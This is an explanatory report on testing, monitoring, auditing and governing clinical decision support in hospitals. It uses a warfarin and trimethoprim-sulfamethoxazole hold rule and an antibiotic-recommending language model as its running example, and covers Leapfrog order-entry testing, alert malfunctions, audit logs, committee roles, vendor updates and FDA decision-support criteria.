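Each test run needs a label so that people can later tell which system passed. The software behind *MedFailBench* (2026), a benchmark built by clinicians, records the provider, the model, the time and the prompt identifier. It also marks trial runs, so that nobody counts them as evidence. A hospital would also record which versions of the rule and the drug codes it used.

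### The Leapfrog order-entry test

US hospitals already use a common test of this kind for computerized physician order entry (CPOE). The Leapfrog Group, an organisation that rates hospitals on safety, has included it in its survey since 2008. *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) explains the method. Hospital staff enter a set of test patients and orders into their own system within a time limit. The prescriber notes any advice that appears for each order and copies the answers into an online form, which returns a score immediately.

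Seven of the eight categories contain dangerous orders, such as a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin. The eighth contains low-priority combinations that shouldn't produce a warning, so a system that warns about everything loses points. The test also includes orders that shouldn't produce a warning at any hospital. A hospital that reports warnings for these gets the public result "Incomplete Evaluation" and can't retake the test for 120 days.

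To meet the full standard in Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026), a hospital's order-entry system must respond correctly to at least 60% of the test orders, with at least 20 orders tested. Prescribers must also enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through the system. The results page lists every potentially fatal order that the system failed to flag.

In the 2015 survey, hospital systems failed to flag about 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE systems prevent some medication errors, but miss nearly 40%*. Scores have since risen, and Leapfrog Group (2026) reports that the share of hospitals meeting its standard grew from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. But a hospital can meet the standard while getting 40% of the test orders wrong, and the survey is voluntary, so the figures may not describe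 hospitals that don't take part.

The guidance says that Bactrim with warfarin should trigger an alert but doesn't warrant a hard stop, meaning a block that prescribers can't override. A hold that a pharmacist can release is not a hard stop in that sense. The test records only whether advice appeared, so a warning that every doctor dismisses gets the same score as a hold. The test also covers only order entry, so the hospital has to write its own tests for the model and the output check.

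### Silent running

Invented patients have tidy records, so the next step is to run the system on real patients without showing anyone its output. The software stores the model's answers and the results of the checks while doctors work as usual. After a month, staff can count how many orders the warfarin rule would have held and how many of the patients involved really took warfarin.

According to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, NYU Langone Health in New York runs new tools in the background for months at a time. It then shows their alerts to a small group of physicians, who judge whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant.

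A hospital can get a first estimate of how often its coded rules err faster from old records. Zheng, Chua and colleagues, in *From Guardrails to Compilers*, propose running each new set of rules on past patients to measure how often it wrongly refuses an action and how often it wrongly permits one. Old records can mislead because they include facts entered after the doctor placed the order, so a drug list that looks complete now may have been empty at the time.

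Silent running can't show how doctors will react to a hold. It also raises an ethical problem, because the silent rule may flag a woman who is receiving both drugs with no INR test planned. Someone has to read the serious findings every day and call the patient's doctor, even though the rule isn't officially in use.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a system breaks no rules in n test cases. Its true violation rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

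```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n          because ln(0.05) ≈ −3
```

| Cases with no violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 645 | 0.47% |
| 2,935 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In the Duke study of five gates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no violations in 200 synthetic cases with the handoff on. That result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 1.5%. A single violation would have raised that upper bound to about 2.4%. A hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a violation to support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000".

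The formula assumes the cases are independent. The 2,935 clean scenarios for Llama 3.1 70B came from only 645 patient encounters. If scenarios from the same encounter tend to pass or fail together, the bound is closer to 0.47% (3/645) than to 0.1%. The bound also applies only if the test cases resemble the patients the system will be used for and the system doesn't change after testing.

The most doubtful assumption is that the testers would notice every violation. The Duke software counted only breaches of its own 15 rules, so the bound doesn't cover answers like the five that a physician judged potentially harmful even though they passed every rule.

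Random cases are also an inefficient way to test a rule that few patients trigger. Suppose one patient in 500 takes warfarin and gets a recommendation for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. A random sample of 30,000 patients would include about 60 of them, and if the rule held for all 60, the upper bound on its failure rate for these patients would still be 5%. If it held in 3,000 constructed cases, all with warfarin and the antibiotic, the bound would fall to 0.1%, provided the cases vary as much as real records do.

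Repeating a test case helps only if the answer can change, as it may with an AI model. A rule executor gives the same answer every time, so running one scripted patient through it 3,000 times is still one test. It is more useful to check that the test cases reach every line of the coded rule, including the lines that handle unknown values.

### Rules that stopped without anyone noticing

Even a well-tested rule can stop working later. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It estimates how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing each failure period with the normal pattern before and after it.

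| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missed |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, and left their values blank | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missed |
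| Many reminders at once | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease | An outside drug-classification service failed after a server restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The same alert can fire several times for one patient, so these are counts of alerts, not patients. The two failures that produced extra alerts drew complaints almost at once, but the two that silenced alerts lasted for years. One of the extra alerts, which appeared after the upgrade, suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy.

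The amiodarone failure was especially hard to notice. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued, and new patients didn't qualify for the alert until they had been treated for a year. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. A researcher discovered the fault by chance when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and found a gap in the lead-test alert. They suspect that someone changed its rule by mistake while meaning to edit a different one. Nobody had rerun the tests for rules that were supposed to stay the same.

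Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one such malfunction, and none was totally confident of catching every one before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative.

In 2018, Wright, Ai and colleagues analysed a larger collection of 68 cases in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. The cases came from 14 US sites, most of which used commercial record systems. In 14 cases the design was right but someone built the rule incorrectly, and in 11 the design was wrong. Ten cases followed the introduction of new codes. At one medical centre, a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine was added to the drug dictionary but not to the rule that prompted blood tests, so no alert appeared for patients on that brand. Another seven arose when staff moved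 rules between systems, for example by copying a rule into live use without its list of drugs.

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, while reviews of firing data found 17 and testing found only five. Alerts fired wrongly in 33 cases and failed to fire in 18. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, because users are much less likely to report that an alert failed to appear.

The route by which a patient takes a drug is another source of errors. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases with both false and missing alerts. A common cause was a list of routes that included some that don't carry the drug to the rest of the body.

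### Monitoring the rule in use

To catch a silent failure early, the hospital should count each rule's firings every week and compare them with the expected number. Suppose a rule normally fires 40 times a week and one week fires 20 times. If the firings are independent, the standard deviation of a weekly count is roughly the square root of its average:

```
standard deviation = √40 ≈ 6.3
(40 − 20) / 6.3 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations below normal
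```

By chance alone, a count of 20 or fewer would occur about once in 2,700 weeks. A hospital watching 200 such rules would still get a false alarm of this kind about every three months, which is rare enough that it could investigate each one. Holidays and seasons make real counts vary more than they would by chance, so the expected number should allow for them. Wright and colleagues adjusted their expected numbers for weekends and long-term growth.

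When a rule fires less often, it takes longer to detect a failure by counting alerts. The Philadelphia trial of the warfarin stop produced about two alerts a day, or 14 a week. If half of them disappeared, a weekly count of seven would be less than two standard deviations below the expected count, which is weak evidence. After four weeks, the count would be 28 instead of 56, which is nearly four standard deviations below. For a rule that fires a few times a year, counting is useless, and the hospital should instead run a scripted test patient through the live system every night.

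Automatically counting alerts can reveal a failure quickly. One hospital in Wright and colleagues' 2018 collection used an outside service to judge whether scans were appropriate. When the connection to the service broke, alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to none. No doctor complained, but automated monitoring flagged the drop, and the fault lasted four days.

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) reviewed five years of firing rates for 226 rules, using both expert inspection of graphs and statistical limits. They found 21 candidate anomalies in 8,300 alert-months (one alert observed for one month), so the method gives staff few suspicious cases to investigate. It would be more likely to miss a slow decline like the amiodarone one if staff compared each week only with the week before. Comparing firings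 with the number of patients on the drug would help, provided staff count those patients by the drug's ingredient and not by the codes in the rule.

Firings are only one of the counts the hospital needs.

| Count | What a sudden change could mean |
|---|---|
| Violations found afterwards | Orders are reaching patients by a route the rule doesn't cover |
| Blocks and holds | The model has started recommending a forbidden drug more often, or drug lists are going unconfirmed |
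| Handoffs | A model update has made its answers harder for the output check to read |
| Overrides | The rule no longer fits its patients, or approval has become a formality |

Hospitals need to search for violations separately, because a rule's own log omits the cases the rule missed. For example, if a rule requires a pharmacist to approve giving a patient both warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, software can check each night for patients who received both drugs without that approval.

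The reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert can also expose a coding error. In one case that Wright and colleagues collected, doctors kept dismissing an alert that suggested insulin, with comments such as "Patient already received insulin". The doctors were right, because the rule failed to detect some earlier doses.

### An audit-log entry

Counts show that something has changed, but finding out why usually means looking at single decisions. Suppose the doctor accepts the model's recommendation for the 74-year-old woman, the order-entry check holds the order, and a pharmacist approves it. All the details in this entry are invented:

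```
ENTRY            48211
TIME             6 October 2026: model answered 14:02:31, order held 14:05:12,
                 pharmacist approved 14:13:40, doctor signed 14:15:03
PATIENT          record number 000000, woman, 74

The model received the doctor's question and the culture report, but no drug list. The record includes the model's exact version and settings, the prompt version (37), and the raw output: "Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one double-strength tablet twice daily for 3 days. The bacterium is susceptible. Arrange a follow-up visit."

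ORDER TRIED      trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, as recommended
DATA FOR RULE    warfarin active, list confirmed by nurse at 09:40,
                 no pharmacist approval for this order
RULE             warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, version 1.0,
                 drug codes of 1 October 2026
VERDICT          HOLD and send to a pharmacist

PERSON           ordering doctor D-114, approving pharmacist P-027
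OVERRIDE REASON  resistant to all other suitable antibiotics tested
FINAL ORDER      trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for 3 days, lower warfarin
                 dose, extra INR tests

PREVIOUS ENTRY   hash of entry 48210
```

The entry records the data sent to the model separately from the data the rule used. In this case, the rule had the drug list but the model never received it, which explains the bad recommendation. If the log stored both sets together as "patient data", an investigator might conclude that the model had failed to account for the warfarin, and the hospital might replace the model instead of fixing the connection.

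The raw output matters because the doctor may have seen an edited version, or none at all if an output check withheld it. The override reason and the pharmacist's identity help to distinguish a justified override from a system failure. Zheng and colleagues define a justified override as a departure from a rule that allows exceptions, with a recorded reason and sign-off by an authorised person. An override without these counts as a system failure.

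### Replaying a decision

If the woman bleeds a week later, an investigator can run the rule again on the logged data and should get the same verdict, because the rule executor is deterministic. This works only if the hospital has kept everything that went into the verdict, including the drug codes, since rule version 1.0 may give a different verdict with next year's codes. The replay also has to use the logged time, because the rule checks whether the patient took warfarin within the last seven days, and she may not have taken any in the seven days before the investigation.

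Running the model again may not reproduce its original text. Most systems pick each word fragment partly at random. Even when a system is set to always pick the most probable fragment, tiny rounding differences can arise when the server processes requests in different groupings. If two fragments are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one is picked, and every later word can change with it. The vendor may also have retired that version of the model. The stored output is therefore the only reliable evidence of what the model wrote.

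A replay can succeed even when the logged data are wrong. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tested software that blocks unsafe proposals from an AI agent controlling simulated chemical equipment. The researchers recomputed the verdicts on all 1,839 proposals from the logged values and found no mismatches. They describe this as a check that the log is consistent, not an independent test of whether the verdicts were right. In the hospital, a replay would reproduce an error in the drug list. To find that error, someone has to compare the log with another source, such as the woman's usual pharmacy.

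### Protecting the log

A log is poor evidence if the people under investigation can edit it. The usual protection is an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. If the pharmacist's approval contains a mistake, the correction becomes a new entry and the original remains.

A chain of hashes makes tampering visible. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing even one character gives a different code. Each log entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes "HOLD" to "ALLOW" in entry 48211, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 48212. An administrator with full control could recompute every later hash, so the hospital should regularly send the latest one, digitally signed, to an outside party. Zheng and colleagues propose signed checkpoints of this kind but haven't built the system.

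Hashes don't help if the log was wrong or incomplete from the start. When Wright and colleagues investigated the silent lead-test alert, they found that the list of rule changes staff kept by hand had no entry for that rule since 2006. They found a little-known automatic log, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the changes. They had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained. A hospital can avoid this by including the log in its scripted tests. After each run, testers should pick a few patients, replay those patients' verdicts from the log alone, and check that nothing is missing.

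## Who owns the rules inside a hospital

The amiodarone alert in Boston failed for more than three years because a drug's code changed and nobody updated the rule. Weekly counts or an audit log can expose such a fault, but only if someone is assigned to read them and has the authority to act. Hospitals don't always decide who that is. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody is clearly responsible for buying, testing, monitoring or correcting clinical AI, or where the people responsible don't do this work consistently.

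### Who does what

Different people usually look after the warfarin rule and the language model. Most hospitals have a committee of doctors and pharmacists that decides how staff use drugs, and this committee is the natural place to approve a drug rule. The model needs people who understand software, data and privacy as well as medicine, so many hospitals have set up a separate AI committee. One workable division of the work is:

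| Role | Job | What this role can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drug committee | Approves the rule's wording, its exceptions and who may override it | Can retire the rule |
| Rule owner, here a pharmacist who specialises in blood thinners | Reads the rule's counts, answers questions about it and proposes changes | Can demand an urgent correction |
| Informatics staff | Code, test and release the rule, and keep its drug codes up to date | Can restore the previous version, with the owner's agreement |
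| AI committee | Approves the model, the tasks it may do and the plan for monitoring it | Can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Clinical safety lead | Investigates harm and near misses | Can suspend the model immediately |
| Vendor | Supplies the model and announces updates | Can withdraw a faulty version of the model, but can't change the hospital's rule |

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* similarly recommends one named clinical owner and an oversight body with members from several professions. The vendor may supply documents and updates, but the hospital remains responsible for authorising the tool and should keep its own record of the version in use. Before launch, the oversight body approves the tool's intended and prohibited uses, the patients it is for, the data it depends on and how often to review it. For generative AI, Ko (2026), of Chi Mei Medical Center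 in Taiwan, adds limits on what the model may write back into the patient record.

The rule needs an owner as well as a committee because a committee that meets once a month won't notice that the pharmacy has started stocking a new brand of warfarin. The owner might notice, and the pharmacy's buyers would at least know whom to tell.

A hospital can easily leave no one responsible for the connection between the record and the model. In the invented log entry for the woman on warfarin, the rule had access to her drug list, but the model never received it. The drug committee could blame the model, while the AI committee could blame the record system. If the AI committee has to approve the model's data sources before launch, it can also name someone to check that they still work.

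### A new exception to the warfarin rule

Suppose pharmacists have approved warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole 60 times in six months, and 40 of those approvals were for patients with HIV who needed the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia. The HIV clinic asks the hospital to stop holding these orders. The change could go through the following steps:

1. The clinic's pharmacist sends the rule owner a request with the 40 cases, including each patient's INR results and any bleeding.
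2. The drug committee rejects "patients with HIV" as too broad. It approves an exception for patients who take the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia and have an INR test booked within five days.
3. Informatics staff code the exception as version 1.1. If the system can't find a booked test, the exception doesn't apply and the order goes to a pharmacist as before.
4. A pharmacist who didn't write the code compares it with the committee's wording. Staff then run all the scripted patients again, with new ones such as an HIV patient who has no test booked.
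5. Informatics staff release version 1.1 on a weekday morning, when people are available to deal with problems, and keep version 1.0 ready to restore.
6. After three months, the owner reports how many orders used the exception and how many of those patients actually had the INR test.

The five days and three months are placeholders, and the committee should set the actual periods. The last step matters most because the exception replaces a pharmacist's review with a blood test that may never happen. If a third of the patients miss the test, the committee should restore the hold, even if no one has bled.

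The coding step may also reveal a problem the committee couldn't see. Some hospitals restrict access to HIV clinic records, so the rule may not be able to read the reason for the prescription. The order would then still go to a pharmacist, which is safe, but the clinic would get no benefit from the change.

A hospital should not wait for a monthly meeting to correct a dangerous error. If someone discovers that the rule counts warfarin as stopped after seven hours instead of seven days, the rule's owner and one member of the informatics staff should be able to correct it that afternoon. They would still test the correction, and the committee would review it at its next meeting.

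### A vendor's model update

If the vendor announces that it will replace the model in 30 days, the update needs the same steps as the exception. But the request comes from the vendor, the AI committee decides instead of the drug committee, and nobody at the hospital can read the change line by line.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating model updates as formal changes, with pass criteria set beforehand, a documented approval, and the ability to suspend the system or return to the old version. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, describes AEGIS, a method from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden that assigns each new version one of four outcomes: approval, conditional approval, referral for clinical review, or rejection. A separate alarm can flag problems with the version already in use. Under a conditional approval, the hospital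 might let the new model summarise records but not recommend drugs until staff have confirmed that the output check can still read its answers.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much an update can change an AI tool's performance. The team, several of whom work for Canvas Medical, tested seven versions of the company's Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring criteria for 823 cases. The first four versions had different prompts, data formats and ways of detecting instructions, but their median scores were all between 83% and 84%. The fifth used newer underlying models and scored 94.7%.

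The new models therefore seem to have made more difference than any of the developers' earlier changes. This update was an improvement, but a model that changes so much needs a full retest. The median reveals little about the worst answers, and the standard deviation of the fifth version's scores was still about 28 points. Clinicians also found treatment plans, including medication changes, especially hard to turn into scoring criteria.

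A new version could score higher overall but recommend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for three scripted patients on warfarin for whom the old version would have issued a warning. The average score would not show this, so the hospital should require the new version to pass the warfarin cases separately.

If the new model recommends the antibiotic more often, the hold at order entry will still catch those orders, but pharmacists will have more of them to review.

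### Central committees and local control

Hospitals disagree about how much of this work a central committee should do. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, told Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee can become a "choke point" for new AI tools. Emory encourages its clinical specialties and other departments to set up their own AI governance because they know what they need. A decision goes to a higher level if it involves AI that acts on its own with patients, agentic behaviour, a conflict of interest, or unauthorised AI use. Safdar's central team designs the overall system, manages the portfolio of AI projects and evaluates their performance. He doesn't give a fixed review interval or say who can switch a tool off.

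None of those four triggers clearly covers a model that recommends antibiotics to doctors. The model doesn't interact with patients, and if it only writes text, it isn't an agent. A department using only this list could approve the model locally, even though a bad recommendation could cause a serious bleed. A hospital copying Emory's approach should add a trigger for any tool that recommends drugs or supplies data to a binding rule.

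*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes an even more open arrangement at one US health system, whose tool, Scout, searches and summarises patient records. Clinicians specify reusable tasks for Scout and evaluate the results, while senior leaders support the security review and set training requirements. Users ran 752 of these tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two completed the central review for system-wide use.

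Scout's safeguard is traceability: each task has an identifier, and the system logs every use with its response, citations, cost and user feedback. Staff can sample the answers, re-evaluate a task after a model change, and find the users affected by a defect. The researchers recommend more review for tasks that reach more people. This seems reasonable for searches, where reviewing all 752 tasks first would have taken a long time, but staff can find a bad answer in the logs only after someone has seen it. The follow-up after system-wide access also lasted only 29 days, too short to show how well this works across several model updates.

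Other hospitals centralise more control. *Building practical AI governance in healthcare* summarises a 2025 case study by Kim, Hasan and colleagues of a Canadian hospital that placed its AI committee under its existing digital health committee. The AI committee's members include clinicians, technical staff, ethicists, researchers and patients, and they refined the hospital's policies by applying them to different AI tools. NYU Langone controls the stages of a launch. According to TechTarget, a tool there runs silently for months while people study it, including physicians who specialise in decision support and a group that runs rapid comparison tests. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, doctors who already know a new tool are on hand when it goes live in case of problems.

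None of these accounts compares central with local control, so they can't show which is safer, but the case for central control of binding rules is strong. The woman's warfarin may come from cardiology and her antibiotic from the emergency department. If each department could write its own exceptions, the system might hold her order from one doctor and allow the same order from another. The drug committee should approve one version of each binding rule for the whole hospital. Departments can have more freedom with tasks such as summarising a clinic letter.

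### Evidence on oversight after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends as soon as the software goes live.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Yesil doesn't name the review's authors or journal, which makes the finding hard to check. Twelve studies is a small sample, and a paper about building a model may not mention who monitored it two years later. Scout's logging and user feedback show that at least one health system has a formal mechanism. The finding is still plausible, because researchers can publish a successful launch, but the years of monitoring that follow rarely produce a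 paper.

Survey results are less bleak. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports how many of the hospitals using machine learning evaluated all or most of their models.

| Evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not reported | 58.1% |

Hospitals reported these answers themselves, and "monitoring" could mean anything from daily checks to one report a year. The survey asked about predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of deterioration, so it doesn't show how many hospitals monitor a language model's recommendations.

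Language models have since spread quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations, but 54% of hospitals used some form of AI, predictive or generative, for clinical decision support. They warn that such fast adoption makes it harder to develop effective governance.

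Some hospitals treat a doctor's review of each AI answer as their oversight. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, called this approach unsustainable in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. He said people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and there aren't enough of them. A doctor reading one answer also can't see that the model has started recommending an antibiotic twice as often as last month.

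Researchers still know little about which kind of monitoring works. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, argues that the case for monitoring is already established and that hospitals now need evidence on how to do it, including which measurements should trigger action.

### What to settle before launch

Each rule needs a named owner and a deputy. The hospital should be able to list every rule whose owner has left and assign a new owner before the next review is due.

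Someone on duty must also be able to suspend the model. In a radiology example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lets oversight staff narrow a system's use, suspend it, or require an update. For the antibiotic model, the clinical safety lead or a deputy should be able to stop drug recommendations at night without waiting for the vendor or a committee. Restarting them can take longer and should require the AI committee's agreement.

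Switching off a binding rule should be harder than suspending the model. The warfarin rule can't reliably protect patients if one person can disable it because a colleague finds it annoying. If there is an urgent reason to disable it, such as a software fault that makes it hold every order in the hospital, two people could do so together. Pharmacists would then have to check the affected orders by hand until the rule works again.

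The hospital also needs a fallback for when the model is off. Doctors can return to the written guidelines and the order menu, and the hold at order entry should keep running. The hold fails if its rule relies on the model, for example to find "Coumadin" in clinic letters, so while the model is off the rule should treat warfarin use as unknown unless staff have confirmed the drug list. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends planning how to return to an earlier version before launching any high-risk application. Staff should practise the fallback, because a doctor who has used the model every day for a year may have forgotten where to find the guidelines.

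Staff should be able to report a near miss in seconds, preferably with a button next to the model's answer that attaches the log entry. A bad recommendation stopped by the warfarin hold still counts as a near miss, because the same fault could produce an error that no rule covers. In one case, a clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The developers traced this to vague instructions about identifying speakers, rewrote them, and switched to better speech-recognition software. Reports of such mix-ups then fell.

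Fewer reports don't always mean fewer errors. In Hyperscribe's feedback, the share of entries reporting an error fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, but there were only 107 entries over the three months. Clinicians may also stop reporting a fault they have got used to. The safety lead should compare the number of reports with the number of held orders, which doesn't depend on anyone submitting a report.

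The vendor controls several of these arrangements, so the hospital has to write them into the contract. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists software versions, update policies, auditability and responsibility after an adverse event among the points to settle when buying a system. For the antibiotic model, the terms could be:

| Subject | What the hospital should ask for |
|---|---|
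| Updates | Written notice, and early access to the new version for testing |
| Old versions | The right to keep the current version until the new one passes, with an agreed end date |
| Emergency fixes | Permission for the vendor to act at once, with same-day notice and a retest afterwards |
| Suspension | A switch that the hospital controls |
| Logs | Full inputs and outputs, in a format the hospital can store itself, including after the contract ends |
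| Incidents | A deadline for the vendor to report faults that other customers have found |
| Subcontractors | The same terms for any other company whose model the product uses |

Unless the contract requires the vendor to keep running the old model, a hospital that rejects an update can only switch the service off. A vendor may refuse to run an old model for long because doing so is expensive, and a single hospital has little bargaining power against a large company.

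The subcontractor term is easy to forget. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of hospitals using generative AI had models from third-party developers and 61% had models from their record-system vendor. Of the hospitals using AI for decision support, 41% had tools from both their record-system vendor and other sources. An update from either supplier could change the recommendations, so the hospital needs notice from both.

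### The burden on small hospitals

Many hospitals don't have the staff for all this. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen says that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its introduction can cost $300,000 to $500,000. The figure is rough, since he was repeating what people at large health systems had told him, but most US hospitals are small community hospitals that couldn't pay even a fraction of it for every tool.

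Hyperscribe's published costs are lower. Computing for all seven versions cost about $25,000, or roughly $3,600 per version. The larger expense was 919 hours of clinicians' time. Shah and colleagues value the 17.7 minutes spent on one set of scoring criteria at about $29.50, which implies about $100 an hour and a total of about $92,000. The clinicians don't have to repeat most of that work for each update. These are a company's costs for testing its own product, and they don't include checking how it behaves in a particular hospital.

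Small hospitals are adopting AI anyway. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, the small and mostly remote hospitals that receive special US government funding, were 8.2 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI after adjusting for other differences. They found no such gap for generative AI. However, independent hospitals were about 16 percentage points less likely to use generative AI than hospitals in larger systems.

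Much of the published guidance doesn't suit hospitals with limited resources. Hussein, Zink and colleagues, in *Advancing Healthcare AI Governance*, reviewed 22 governance frameworks and found that many assume extensive resources. Patient Safety Learning's *AI governance* (2025) also notes a lack of practical guidance for organisations without dedicated AI teams. *From Principles to Practice* offers a framework with levels of oversight that depend on how advanced a hospital's digital systems are, and a checklist for reviewing AI tools. Its developers tested it in workshops and on example tools, which shows that people can use it but not that it prevents harm.

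Cohen argues that hospitals should share more, because repeating the same evaluation at many hospitals and keeping the results private is wasteful. One hospital can test whether a model keeps the warfarin warning when a doctor objects, and others using the same version can rely on much of the result. Neighbouring hospitals can also share the coded rule and its scripted patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI unveils governance playbooks for responsible AI adoption* describes one attempt to give health systems common procedures.

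Someone who knows the hospital has to do some of the work locally. Nobody elsewhere can check whether the hospital's drug lists are up to date, whether the rule includes the hospital's own code for Coumadin, or whether a pharmacist answers the phone at three in the morning. These checks cost far less than vetting a model.

A small hospital can do this with fewer than six separate bodies. Its drug committee can also approve AI tools, with outside technical help, and one pharmacist can own all of its binding drug rules. A second person should still check each change. If the hospital can't afford to test and monitor a model that recommends drugs, it can do without the model and keep the hold at order entry.

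## What law and accreditation require

None of the laws and standards discussed here requires a hospital to hold an order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole when the patient takes warfarin; the hospital sets that rule itself. Regulators mostly deal with the surrounding software and its records. For each law or standard, a hospital needs to know whether it must enforce any rule, whether a person must be able to review or override the software, and what it must record and for how long. The answers often differ for the coded rule and the model, even when both act on the same order.

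### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

A company that sells a medical device in the United States must meet FDA requirements, which for riskier devices include a review before sale. In 2016, Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. Two law-firm summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), discuss the criteria. To fall outside the definition, software must meet all four:

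1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

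The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January. The guidance replaced a 2022 version whose critics, according to Covington, argued that the FDA had added conditions without a basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the new version without seeking public comment and that it never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as promoting AI innovation.

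The coded warfarin rule easily meets the first criterion because it reads only a drug list and an order. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* explains that a single laboratory result can count as medical information, whereas the FDA considers continuous or repeated measurements a pattern or signal. A rule that checks the latest INR is therefore more likely to meet the criterion than one that analyses a month of INR results. MedROAD V3 would probably be a device because it analyses intensive-care measurements.

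The third criterion used to be a problem for software that recommends one treatment instead of a list. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA intends to use enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means that the FDA won't apply its device requirements, even though the software may legally be a device. One example Mondaq lists is software that uses a patient's history to recommend a specific FDA-approved antibiotic for a health professional to consider. Enforcement discretion doesn't cover the same software if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

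This example is close to the model that advises the woman's doctor, but her case may differ. If the laboratory has reported several antibiotics that would work, there is more than one appropriate option, and a model that names only one may not qualify.

The fourth criterion is harder for a language model to meet. According to Mondaq, the software's inputs, data quality, methods and limitations should be clear enough for a clinician to evaluate the recommendation. The answer that recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole cited a real laboratory result that the doctor could check, but it didn't show that the model had never received a drug list. A notice from the surrounding software, such as "Medicines not available to this tool", would give the doctor a better chance of reviewing the basis for the recommendation. A coded rule can simply show its condition and the warfarin entry that met it.

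### Whether a hold still "supports" the doctor

The four criteria concern recommendations, and none mentions software that stops an order, so it is debatable whether the warfarin hold still "supports" a clinician who can review its basis.

Mondaq summarises the FDA's approach as allowing "options rather than commands", and a block looks a lot like a command. If a doctor reads the reason for the block and disagrees but still can't prescribe, the opportunity to review the basis doesn't affect the outcome.

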